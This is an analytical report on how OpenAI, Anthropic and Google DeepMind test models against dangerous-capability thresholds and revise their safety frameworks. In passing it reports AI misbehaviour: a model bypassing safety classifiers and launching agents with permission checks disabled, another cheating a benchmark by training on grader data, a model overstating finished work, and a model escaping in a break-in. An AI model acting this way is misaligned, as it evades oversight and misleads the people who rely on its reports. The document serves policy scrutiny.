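Outside testers were still short of time in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute examined how easily someone could monitor Astra's reasoning, and noted in the card that it had limited time and couldn't complete its tests of the model working as an agent. The work concerned monitoring rather than a capability threshold, but the two are related because a model's reasoning would be one of the few places to notice if it deliberately did badly on a danger test.

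OpenAI's slowdown over Astra shows that the company will take more time when early results alarm it. The Financial Times's account was about the more common situation, in which the company hasn't seen anything alarming yet and a short test makes it less likely to find anything.

Frequent releases add to the time pressure. Anthropic dated its system cards for Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 within about six and a half weeks of each other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as no more capable overall than Fable 5, so Anthropic could rely on its work on Fable 5 when assessing the other two. This is reasonable as long as the strongest model is tested thoroughly, because any mistake in that testing carries over to the others.

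### In use before any report

All these dates are counted from the public release, but a developer's own staff may have been using the model for weeks or months by then. Anthropic says that before release, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. When it monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company, it found that in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, the model got around safety classifiers or started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish its users' tasks. The public learned of these cases when the card came out.

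An unreleased model can also do harm outside the company, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. OpenAI has since tightened its rules for Astra-based models. These models must pass alignment tests before staff can use them, and then go through a period of restricted use before OpenAI makes them widely available inside the company as coding agents.

Internal use matters most for the self-improvement threshold. Biological and cyber thresholds are mainly about what customers might do, so a report on release day comes out roughly when those risks begin. The self-improvement threshold is about a model speeding up the developer's own research, which can begin as soon as staff have access. When OpenAI published its finding that Astra was below High in self-improvement, its researchers had already been using the model, and the large training run for future versions had resumed six days earlier.

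## Do the reported scores support the conclusion?

A developer can test the right version of its model and publish the scores on time, yet still leave readers unable to check its conclusion. Readers cannot tell whether a score of 59% indicates danger unless someone explains what a dangerous model would have scored. A developer that concludes its model is not dangerous therefore has to state, roughly, that a model able to help with the harm in question would have done better on these tests, and explain why. Stein-Perlman's main complaint in 2025 was that developers usually left this out.

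### Four findings from 2025

The best-known case is OpenAI's finding that o3 was below High in biology. OpenAI reported four tests in the o3 card and compared the results with experts' scores on three of them:

| Test | Experts' scores | How o3 did |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on the five stages of creating a biological threat | None given | Above 20% at every stage; "reaching saturation" |
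| 350 multiple-choice questions on virology experiments that went wrong | Average 40% | Above the average |
| 108 open questions on errors in laboratory protocols | Median 42%, consensus 54% | Below the consensus; one version above the median |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory knowledge | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Between the two |

Critics overstated these results when they said OpenAI's models matched or beat the experts on every test that had a comparison. o3 never reached a consensus score, and on the protocol questions only the helpful-only version with web access beat the median expert. The virology result is also weak evidence of danger, because GPT-4o, a model from the year before, had already beaten the same average.

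The scores were mixed, and OpenAI didn't explain which comparison counted. It wrote that several tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of High, which it could hardly have known without some idea of what score would reach that threshold. It also argued that o3 could help experts plan to reproduce a known threat, but that the risk was limited because experts already know so much. That may be true, but the High threshold is about novices, and OpenAI didn't explain why help that was good enough for experts would be of little use to novices.

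A later card casts doubt on the most reassuring of the four results. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking also scored below the experts' consensus on the protocol questions, yet OpenAI was treating it as High in biology. Such a score evidently wasn't enough to rule out High in 2026. Either that was already true in 2025, or OpenAI had become more cautious.

In cybersecurity, the critics' main example was deep research, which solved 70% of the professional capture-the-flag challenges. In the *Deep research System Card* (2025), OpenAI rated the model Medium, the highest rating that still allowed a release, and gave no cutoff for High. Two months later, it judged o3's 59% too low for High. OpenAI mentions in the o3 card that it compares these scores with thresholds, but the text doesn't give the thresholds. OpenAI had built deep research on an early version of o3, but even with scores from two such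 closely related models, readers couldn't tell whether 80% would have changed either finding.

OpenAI had a good explanation available, but published it a year later, in the GPT-5.4 card. The card points out that capture-the-flag challenges test isolated skills along attack paths scripted in advance. They leave out much of what a real campaign requires, such as deceiving people and adapting to defenders, so a model could solve most of them and be unable to run a large attack. One paragraph explaining this in 2025 would have answered a good part of the criticism.

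For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice scores on biological and chemical knowledge, without saying how well people do on the questions or what score would have worried it. It concluded that the model was below the critical level because it couldn't yet help consistently with all the hardest steps. That judgment seems to have come from open-ended tests whose results weren't published. If so, the six scores weren't really the evidence for the conclusion. Google reported its ordinary benchmarks more carefully in the model card, giving the exact versions it had tested, the sampling settings and the number of attempts, and averaging the smaller benchmarks over several trials.

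Google DeepMind gave readers more information about cybersecurity. Its model apparently solved four of the 12 hardest challenges on a new benchmark, enough to reach the alert threshold but not the critical level. But readers could not tell how far the score was from the critical level.

Anthropic's finding for Claude Sonnet 4 had a different problem. Anthropic's main stated reason for clearing the model was that it was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which was released at the same time. Anthropic had applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4 because it couldn't clearly rule out that Opus 4 would help someone make a biological weapon. If Opus 4 was well over the threshold, a somewhat weaker model could be over it too.

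Comparing a model with a stronger one is sound when the stronger one is below the threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic cleared Sonnet 5 on automated AI research this way. Sonnet 5 did worse on every automated evaluation than Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already judged to be below the threshold.

Publishing a cutoff doesn't help much if readers can't interpret it. For Opus 4, Anthropic ran a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and it counted a fivefold improvement from using the model as a significant additional risk. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) noticed that people with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic didn't say whether the scale stopped at 100%. If it did, no model could reach the cutoff, because five times 25% is 125%.

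### When a model passes the rule-out test

A rule-out test is informative only when a model fails it. Once models score near the maximum, the test no longer supports a finding that they are not dangerous. It doesn't show that they are dangerous either, because a model that passes an easy task may still fail a harder one.

This can happen quickly. OpenAI reported that o3 couldn't get through either practice network unaided. Eleven months later, it listed passes on both in the GPT-5.4 card, even for the older GPT-5.2 Thinking. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that scores on OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. But scores are hard to compare across reports. In April, o3 had scored 59% on the professional challenges. GPT-5 is very unlikely to have been only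 half as good at hacking as o3, so OpenAI had presumably changed the challenges or the scoring.

OpenAI has responded to saturation by making its tests harder. It now asks models to pick every correct answer to the virology questions instead of one, which lowers the typical expert's score to about 22%, but all the models in the GPT-5.4 card beat that as well. It also built a new test from 52 protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories. The scientists had altered any that came from a published paper, so that a model couldn't look up the answers. Twelve experts with doctorates took the test, and OpenAI uses the 80th-percentile expert's score, 36.4%, as its indicative threshold. This is an improvement on the o3 card because readers can see what the threshold is and how OpenAI set it.

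Developers also drop tests. Anthropic plans to retire one that checks whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening done by companies that make DNA to order. The test's automatic grader may reject designs that would work and accept others that wouldn't. Claude Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of the ten viruses in the test, but the grader's possible errors make this low score nearly as hard to interpret as a high one.

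A developer can also stop reporting a null result, as OpenAI did in cybersecurity. OpenAI found that each of the severely harmful past cyber incidents it studied had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It then chose a test for each skill. It reasoned that a model that does badly on any of the tests is below High, but that doing well on all three doesn't prove a model is High. GPT-5.4 did well enough on all three, so OpenAI treated it as High, though it said it couldn't be certain.

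This is the kind of argument that was missing in 2025, and outsiders can dispute its parts. For example, they might doubt that future attacks will need the same three skills, or that the tests are easy enough to rule anything out. OpenAI itself lists some weaknesses. Its practice networks have no active defenders, and one of the three tests covers only web applications.

### Automated AI research

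Developers have moved furthest from tests to judgment in assessing whether models can automate AI research. Two months after Anthropic fell back on its staff survey for Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview beat the best human results on all the automated tests, according to *Section 2*, a third-party digest of that model's system card. On one task it made a piece of code run 399 times faster, compared with 190 times for Opus 4.6. Anthropic threw out some runs because the model had cheated, in one case by finding the grader's test data and training on it. Anthropic surveyed 18 employees this time, and was less confident in its null result than for any earlier model.

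By September, Anthropic had stopped running these tests. It found that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold because the model wasn't close to replacing Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, and because Anthropic hadn't observed AI doubling the pace of its progress for a sustained period. These reasons match the two ways a model can now cross the threshold. Anthropic had given the first reason for Opus 5 in July. Replacing the whole research staff is a much higher bar than doing the job of one entry-level researcher, which was the standard for Opus 4.6.

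Daily use is in some ways better evidence than a benchmark, because the question is whether the model can do the researchers' work, and Anthropic saw how it performed on real projects for people who wanted it to succeed. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how much of a job it had finished, and failed to verify important claims. Replacing everyone is such a high bar that the gap may be obvious without a test. But Anthropic quotes no examples in the card, and outsiders will find "not close" harder to judge as the gap narrows.

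The evidence on acceleration is harder to accept on trust. A sustained doubling becomes visible only after it has gone on for a while, so its absence is weak evidence about what a newly trained model is about to do. Measuring acceleration also requires an estimate of how fast the research would have gone without AI. Anthropic has internal measures of this, but it removed many of them from the public version of its August 2026 risk report. Outsiders can see an index of general capability, on which Mythos 5.1 falls roughly on the trend since Mythos Preview, and METR's outside testing, which was consistent with Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic was less confident in August than in earlier reports, partly because it saw early signs of possible acceleration.

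OpenAI still uses tests. It wrote that GPT-5.4's results on three of them "indicate we can rule this out", where "this" is the ability of a good mid-career research engineer. In one test, the model tries to reproduce code changes from a large internal codebase, and in another it enters 30 machine-learning competitions. GPT-5.4 did better than earlier models on both, and much better on the competitions. OpenAI doesn't explain what scores would have counted as High.

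The third test has the most reassuring scores. It consists of 20 real problems that each took a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve, and the best model solved about 8% of them. But a mid-career engineer working alone might also fail most of these problems, so a model that scores 8% could still be as good as the engineer. The low score is convincing evidence against Critical, which requires fully automated research. To test whether it is also evidence against High, OpenAI could give a few of its own engineers the same problems under the same conditions and publish their scores.

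Google DeepMind now publishes its full results on dangerous capabilities in separate reports and uses model cards for summaries. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), for example, covers four risks, including machine-learning research. Such a report gives the company much more room to explain its reasoning than it had when it reported six scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the extra length helps only if the company uses it to explain what result would have changed its mind.

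### Expert ratings in biology

Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the rare experts needed for a novel biological weapon also depends on judgment, because the model did well on the relevant automated tests. In one, which Anthropic runs with Dyno Therapeutics, models get measurements for a set of RNA sequences, predict the values for others and design new sequences that should score higher. Dyno had given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in this field. Mythos 5.1 scored above their 90th percentile on prediction and their 75th on design. In another test, it predicted which altered virus shells would assemble properly, and did better than a standard protein model using its general knowledge alone.

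Anthropic considers these tests necessary but not sufficient, so it relied on experts who tried to develop weapons scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 4 means the model gave rare insights that only a world-leading expert could provide. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert has yet given any model a 4. The scale gives readers at least an implicit cutoff, which most of the 2025 findings lacked. But the panel was small and its members didn't always agree. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0.

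Another exercise is harder to reconcile with the finding. Five teams each had 16 hours and the model's help to plan how to protect crops against an engineered fungus. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had only general microbiologists. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

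Five teams are too few to show much, and the specialists weren't among the few world-leading experts the threshold refers to. Still, someone who gave this exercise more weight than they gave the ratings could reasonably conclude that Anthropic can't rule the capability out. Anthropic applied its stricter biology safeguards anyway, which suggests that it takes the possibility seriously.

### Do written tests predict practical help?

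All these findings depend on how well a model's performance in on-screen tests predicts what someone could do with its help in a laboratory. In 2025, multiple-choice and similar benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, by Ho and Berg's count. They found that models had saturated most of the public benchmarks, but that this was hard to interpret. A low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous. In the protocol questions, for instance, models have to find errors inserted into published methods, whereas a real attacker could just follow the correct version.

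Skeptics add that making a weapon takes manual skill and a well-equipped laboratory, and that written tests measure neither. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, agrees that researchers often haven't established whether accuracy on written tasks predicts success in a laboratory. Developers also use one benchmark of hazardous knowledge to check methods for removing that knowledge from a model, but the review cautions that a lower score afterwards doesn't prove the knowledge is gone.

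Two studies with models from mid-2025 allow a rough comparison. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI models helped novices with biology tasks done on a computer. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with AI models and working with only the internet. Another 47, who could program, did longer tasks either with AI or with only the internet. Participants were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). With AI, they also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

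Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. They had no instructions and had to choose the right materials themselves.

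Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without, but the difference just missed statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

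Models of roughly the same generation made novices about four times as accurate in on-screen tasks and perhaps 1.4 times as successful in the laboratory. The studies measured different things in different people, so the ratio between these figures means little, but the models probably did help less in the laboratory.

### What a developer needs to show

These results support the developers' best reply to the critics, that a model can beat experts on written questions and still give a novice little practical help. They are also some evidence that OpenAI was right about o3, though OpenAI didn't have them at the time. But a developer that dismisses high scores because the tests are poor guides to practice still needs other evidence for its finding that its model is not dangerous.

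The best evidence would be a practical trial with the kind of people the threshold is about. The developer would have to say beforehand how large an improvement counts as meaningful help, then run a trial big enough to rule out an improvement of that size. Hong and colleagues' trial was too small to do this, at least for the core tasks. Its 95% interval for the effect of AI on completing them runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the rate without AI. The upper end is a rise from 6.6% to about 17%, which many people would call meaningful.

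A standard formula gives a rough idea of the size required. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from $p_1 = 6.6\%$ to $p_2 = 13.2\%$, with a one-sided test and a 5% false-alarm rate, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx 250$$

people, more than three times as many as this trial had. Tracking each step of the work, as Hong and colleagues also did, gets more information out of fewer people, but the developer would have to explain how much partial progress matters.

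A trial's results also go out of date. Some of the obstacles in 2025 came from participants' lack of manual skill, which a better chatbot may not fix. Others were the models' own mistakes. When participants tried to assemble DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which a stronger model might well get right. A developer that relies on an old trial should therefore check whether its new model still makes the mistakes that held people back.

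Nobody can run an eight-week laboratory study for every release. Ho and Berg suggest running one regularly, perhaps every six months. They also warn that such a study can overstate the danger, because participants are given a working laboratory that real attackers might struggle to obtain, or understate it, because participants have less time and probably less motivation than real attackers.

Without evidence of this kind, a developer whose model beats experts on written tests usually cannot rule out that the model is dangerous. Anthropic took this position on Opus 4 in 2025, and Ho and Berg largely agreed, even though they didn't think the tests were strong evidence that AI could help amateurs make a biological weapon.

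## Were thresholds changed to fit the results?

Publishing a cutoff reassures outsiders only if the developer can't change it after seeing the scores. Critics suspect that developers do change cutoffs this way, and the frameworks have changed. OpenAI has replaced its framework once and is rewriting it again, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published at least four versions.

A developer can change the capability threshold, the test for it, or the safeguards that crossing it triggers, though critics often treat all three as a moved threshold. Rewording the threshold can mean that a model needs more or less ability to cross it. The test can change while the wording stays the same, for instance if the developer stops using a strong form of elicitation. Either of these changes can turn a finding of danger into a null result. Weakening the safeguards can't do that, but it makes it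 easier for the company to admit that a model is dangerous.

Any change is suspect if it loosened the rule, was not announced with reasons, and came after a result that put a model near or over the threshold in question. This test only identifies changes that still need an explanation, because a suspect change may turn out to be harmless and a company can announce a bad change and give reasons for it.

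In the earlier illustration, good tests caught 90% of dangerous models and left a 3% chance of danger after a null result. Suppose that in half of the cases where a model scores over the threshold, the developer raises the threshold so that the result counts as null. Then 110 of the 200 dangerous models get a null result instead of 20, along with 760 of the 800 safe ones. The chance of danger after a null result rises to 110 in 870, or about 13%, though the tests are as good as before.

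### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 on 15 April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists six systems for which OpenAI had by then released findings under the old rules: GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. OpenAI had already described deep research as "on the cusp" of High in biology. It published the o3 system card the day after version 2, so it must have had most of o3's results while it was finishing the text. In biology, at least, every change in version 2 came after a relevant result.

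The most visible change was that OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. In 2023 it had set a Critical level for content that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI said in version 2 that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It said it would rely instead on its usage rules and on investigating influence operations.

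Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thought this made sense for ordinary propaganda but not for the old Critical level, because society could not cope with a model that persuasive. He also argued that the point of such a framework is to track risks "long before they become problems". That seems right, and OpenAI's models were not obviously far from the threshold. In the o1 card, OpenAI had placed them at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile of people on a test of changing strangers' minds. But OpenAI had rated them only Medium, so the rules weren't holding back any model when it dropped the category. OpenAI also gave its reasons for the change.

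OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers harmful manipulation. But the framework sets no capability levels for it, and OpenAI prefers monitoring for it after release to testing for it beforehand.

OpenAI also split up its old category of model autonomy. It kept tracking self-improvement, but moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list of "Research Categories", which have no High or Critical thresholds of their own. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the same list. OpenAI explained that its accounts of how autonomous models could cause severe harm were still immature, and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons outside classified settings.

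OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium ratings, saying they played no part in operating the framework. The written rules had given them a part, though, because a High model could be released only once its safeguards had brought its score down to Medium. OpenAI now calls that method flawed and has its advisory group judge the safeguards directly. This is probably an improvement, because a safeguarded model's low score may reflect only its refusals. But readers lost some information, because "below High" covers everything from a harmless model to one just short of High, and they can no longer see whether a model has risen above Low.

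Some of the biology wording changed in ways that OpenAI's change log doesn't state explicitly. In the 2023 version, a model counted as High if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat or someone with basic training to create a threat. Version 2 keeps the criterion for people with basic training, but moves the one for experts to Critical and requires that the new threat be highly dangerous. A model that let completely untrained people create a known threat was Critical in the 2023 version but would be High in version 2.

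OpenAI didn't say that some models would now get a lower rating, though a careful reader could infer it from the general distinction OpenAI drew between High and Critical. The change probably didn't determine o3's rating, because helping experts reproduce known threats would not have met the old expert standard either.

The change to **testing** looks worse. Adler pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI had been the only developer committed to testing versions of its models fine-tuned for dangerous tasks. Version 2 requires the best available scaffolds and a helpful-only version of the model, but it mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights. In the change log, OpenAI describes this passage as providing "more detail" on elicitation and doesn't mention that it had narrowed a commitment. Adler complained about the omission soon after version 2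 came out.

There is a decent argument for the new rule, since customers who can't fine-tune a model can't use the capabilities that fine-tuning would bring out. OpenAI could have made that argument in the change log. The rule matters because extra training is most likely to affect the rating of a model that is already close to the threshold, and OpenAI had just described deep research as close to it.

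Version 2 also tightened some rules. Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called it "clearly better but underspecified". He liked its attention to the risk that a misaligned model could do harm while OpenAI was using it internally, which the old version had covered in one sentence. But he thought the new sections on safeguards committed OpenAI to little, because OpenAI hadn't said how sure it had to be that the safeguards worked.

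### If a rival releases a dangerous model

The most controversial addition to version 2 lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and conclude that lowering the requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to show that it is.

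Anthropic and Google DeepMind had written similar things before OpenAI did. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 allowed it to lower its required safeguards in a similar situation, as long as it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

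The reasoning behind the clause is that attackers will use whichever model is easiest to misuse. If a rival's model will help anyone build a weapon, strict safeguards on an equally capable OpenAI model may protect nobody. But weaker safeguards do add risk if OpenAI's model is more useful to attackers, or if some attackers wouldn't think of using the rival's.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits the damage only slightly. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a careless rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could go down to 55% and still satisfy the requirement. If every company had the same clause, each could weaken its safeguards until they were just better than those of the least careful developer. The other conditions, especially the one about overall risk, would have to prevent this.

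Another part of version 2 lets OpenAI take rivals into account with less publicity. When its advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments". OpenAI does not require a public acknowledgment of this, so a rival's release could influence an ordinary safeguards decision without anyone outside the company knowing.

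The clause doesn't directly affect null results, because it concerns safeguards, not thresholds. OpenAI introduced it before treating any model as High, and openly presented it as a way to avoid a "race to the bottom". OpenAI doesn't appear to have used it so far.

### From December 2025 to the August 2026 rewrite

OpenAI has also redescribed a threshold without revising the framework. On 10 December 2025, after scores on OpenAI's hacking challenges had jumped that autumn, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* reported that the company was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's announcement, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, described High as the ability to develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems using unknown flaws, or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions.

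In the framework, High instead means removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. Attacking a well-defended system through an unknown flaw sounds harder than that, while giving meaningful help with an intrusion sounds easier than automating one. OpenAI didn't explain the difference. It may have been summarizing for a general audience, and within about two months it was treating a new model as High. But until then, a reader checking a borderline null result would have had two standards to choose from.

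In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. It also planned to review the text at least once a year. Astra reached Critical on 1 September 2026, while the April 2025 text was still in force. The wording of the Critical cyber threshold was even older. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, most of the framework dates back to 2023.

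OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August, 11 days after disclosing its doubts about Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework. One of OpenAI's two reasons for the change, the Hugging Face break-in, had exposed a real gap. According to The Next Web, OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

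The new framework does not seem to have come out yet. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". It also wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement-learning run.

So far OpenAI has described changes only to its safeguards, and all of them make the safeguards stricter. It now monitors all reinforcement-learning training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and since 7 August it has monitored all use of Astra with tools. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false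 alarm.

OpenAI may have to add a level above Critical whatever else it decides. The EU's code of practice, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), requires companies to define at least one level of risk that their model hasn't reached. The highest cyber level in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same wording as Critical, and Astra has reached it. Adding a level would be harmless as long as Critical kept its present requirements, but critics would have reason to worry if those requirements moved up to the new level.

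It is also hard to tell how strictly OpenAI applied its old requirements. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the rule for Critical models as a commitment to pause development. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, then continued with smaller training runs. It restarted its largest run four days before it formally rated Astra Critical and declared the safeguards sufficient for release.

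So when OpenAI made the finding that triggers a halt, it considered the condition for ending the halt already met. This order is defensible because OpenAI tightened security as soon as it suspected the result, and waiting for certainty would have been worse. But version 2 contains detailed standards only for High safeguards. Without a published standard for Critical safeguards, outsiders couldn't check whether or when OpenAI had met the condition.

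There is also some doubt about who will draft the new rules. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

### Anthropic's revisions around Claude 4 and in 2026

Anthropic published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023 and a reorganized version in October 2024. On 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before releasing Claude Opus 4, it added a higher threshold for biological and similar weapons that covered help to state programs. It also split its threshold for AI research in two. The lower one was the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. The higher one concerned a dramatic acceleration of AI progress and carried stricter security requirements. The new weapons threshold filled a gap and the split allowed finer distinctions, so it is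 hard to call the revision as a whole looser or stricter. It is also unclear how much Anthropic already knew about Opus 4.

Anthropic's most suspicious policy revision came on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. The company released the model with ASL-3 protections, the stricter safeguards its policy requires for models over the weapons threshold. The revision narrowed what those protections had to cover, so Anthropic no longer had to secure the model's weights against employees with access to the systems that process them.

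Greenblatt objected as soon as Opus 4 came out that Anthropic had quietly weakened the requirements for its stronger safeguards just before it had to meet them. Anthropic had recorded the revision but presented it as minor. When it made the change, it must have had most of its results for Opus 4 and known that the model was likely to need those safeguards. But nothing about the change suggests a manipulated null result. Anthropic left the threshold for needing the safeguards unchanged. METR recorded that in December it still concerned help to people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic also applied the safeguards to Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed the threshold.

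Anthropic may have had a good reason for the change. Protecting weights from the engineers who work with them every day is very difficult, and few companies could honestly claim to do it. But if Anthropic found that it couldn't meet its own standard in time, the public would have benefited from hearing that.

The February 2026 rewrite was much bigger. Earlier that month, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 after acknowledging that it couldn't cleanly rule out that the model had reached the entry-level researcher threshold. The new version dropped the promise to stop on its own if its safeguards fell behind, and by the summer Anthropic was asking whether a model could replace its research staff as a whole. So Anthropic loosened both the threshold and the consequences of reaching it soon after a model had come close.

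However, Anthropic explained this change at length, in its admission about perverse incentives and in Karnofsky's public defense of the rewrite, so the change meets all but one of the conditions for suspicion. It loosened far more than the May 2025 revision did, and a critic might well find it more troubling, but unlike with that revision, critics could see the change and argue with the reasons. A "not crossed" result from after the change is much weaker evidence about how close a model is to doing a junior researcher's job than one from before it.

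### Google DeepMind's revisions

Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, had separate biological thresholds for helping amateurs with known threats and helping experts with new ones. On 4 February 2025, the company replaced both with a single threshold for substantially helping people with few resources cause mass casualties, which left no explicit threshold for experts. OpenAI made a similar change at its High level two months later. Google also removed a general threshold for autonomy and added an approach to models that might deceive their developers.

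Google released the experimental Gemini 2.5 Pro seven weeks later. It may have had early results from that model when it settled the new text, or it may have decided on the text months before. The published record doesn't show which came first, so outsiders can't tell whether the results influenced the change.

On 22 September 2025, Google reworded the threshold again. It now covers actors with "low to medium" resources and depends on whether a model adds to the harm expected, at a severe scale, in a set of reference scenarios. Including better-resourced actors makes the threshold easier to cross. The new reference to expected harm could make it easier or harder to cross, depending on scenarios that Google chooses. In August, Google had reported that its Deep Think model was at the alert threshold for biology, so this change did follow a relevant result. Google gave the general reason that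 it wanted to sharpen its definitions to pick out the most serious threats, but it didn't publish an example of a model that would be rated differently.

Google has tightened its framework in other ways. The September version added harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework. In April 2026, Google added a lower tier that covers models below the older thresholds.

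### Which changes are suspect

The main changes compare as follows.

| Change | What changed | Direction | After a relevant result? | Announced with reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind drops its biology threshold for experts, February 2025 | Threshold | Looser | Unknown | In general terms |
| Anthropic adds a weapons threshold and splits the one for AI research, March 2025 | Threshold | Mixed | Unknown | Yes |
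| OpenAI drops persuasion, April 2025 | Threshold | Looser | Arguably | Yes |
| OpenAI rewords its biology thresholds, April 2025 | Threshold | Looser | Yes | Partly |
| OpenAI narrows its commitment to fine-tuning, April 2025 | Test | Looser | Yes | No |
| OpenAI adds the rival-release clause, April 2025 | Safeguards | Looser | No | Yes |
| Anthropic excludes some insiders, May 2025 | Safeguards | Looser | Almost certainly | Barely |
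| Google DeepMind rewords its biology threshold, September 2025 | Threshold | Unclear | Yes | In general terms |
| OpenAI redescribes High in cybersecurity, December 2025 | Threshold | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Anthropic rewrites its policy, February 2026 | Threshold and safeguards | Looser | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI strengthens monitoring and begins its rewrite, August 2026 | Safeguards | Tighter so far | Yes | Yes |

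OpenAI's narrower commitment to fine-tuning clearly meets all three conditions, and Anthropic's exclusion of insiders comes close enough to count. OpenAI's rewording of its biology thresholds is borderline. None of these changes shows that a company raised a threshold to clear a particular model. The fine-tuning change could have affected a null result only if the extra testing would have put a model over the threshold, and nobody has published that test.

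Companies have little need to hide changes to their thresholds if they can make them openly. The company that loosened its threshold the most in the table fully explained why, and that change altered the meaning of a null result more than either of the suspect changes did.

### Whether to keep a bad threshold

Developers can reasonably answer that the thresholds of 2023 were guesses. OpenAI wrote its first set when no model was close to reaching them, so some were very likely to be set in the wrong place. A company that keeps a bad threshold for consistency will either impose expensive safeguards on harmless models or miss dangerous ones.

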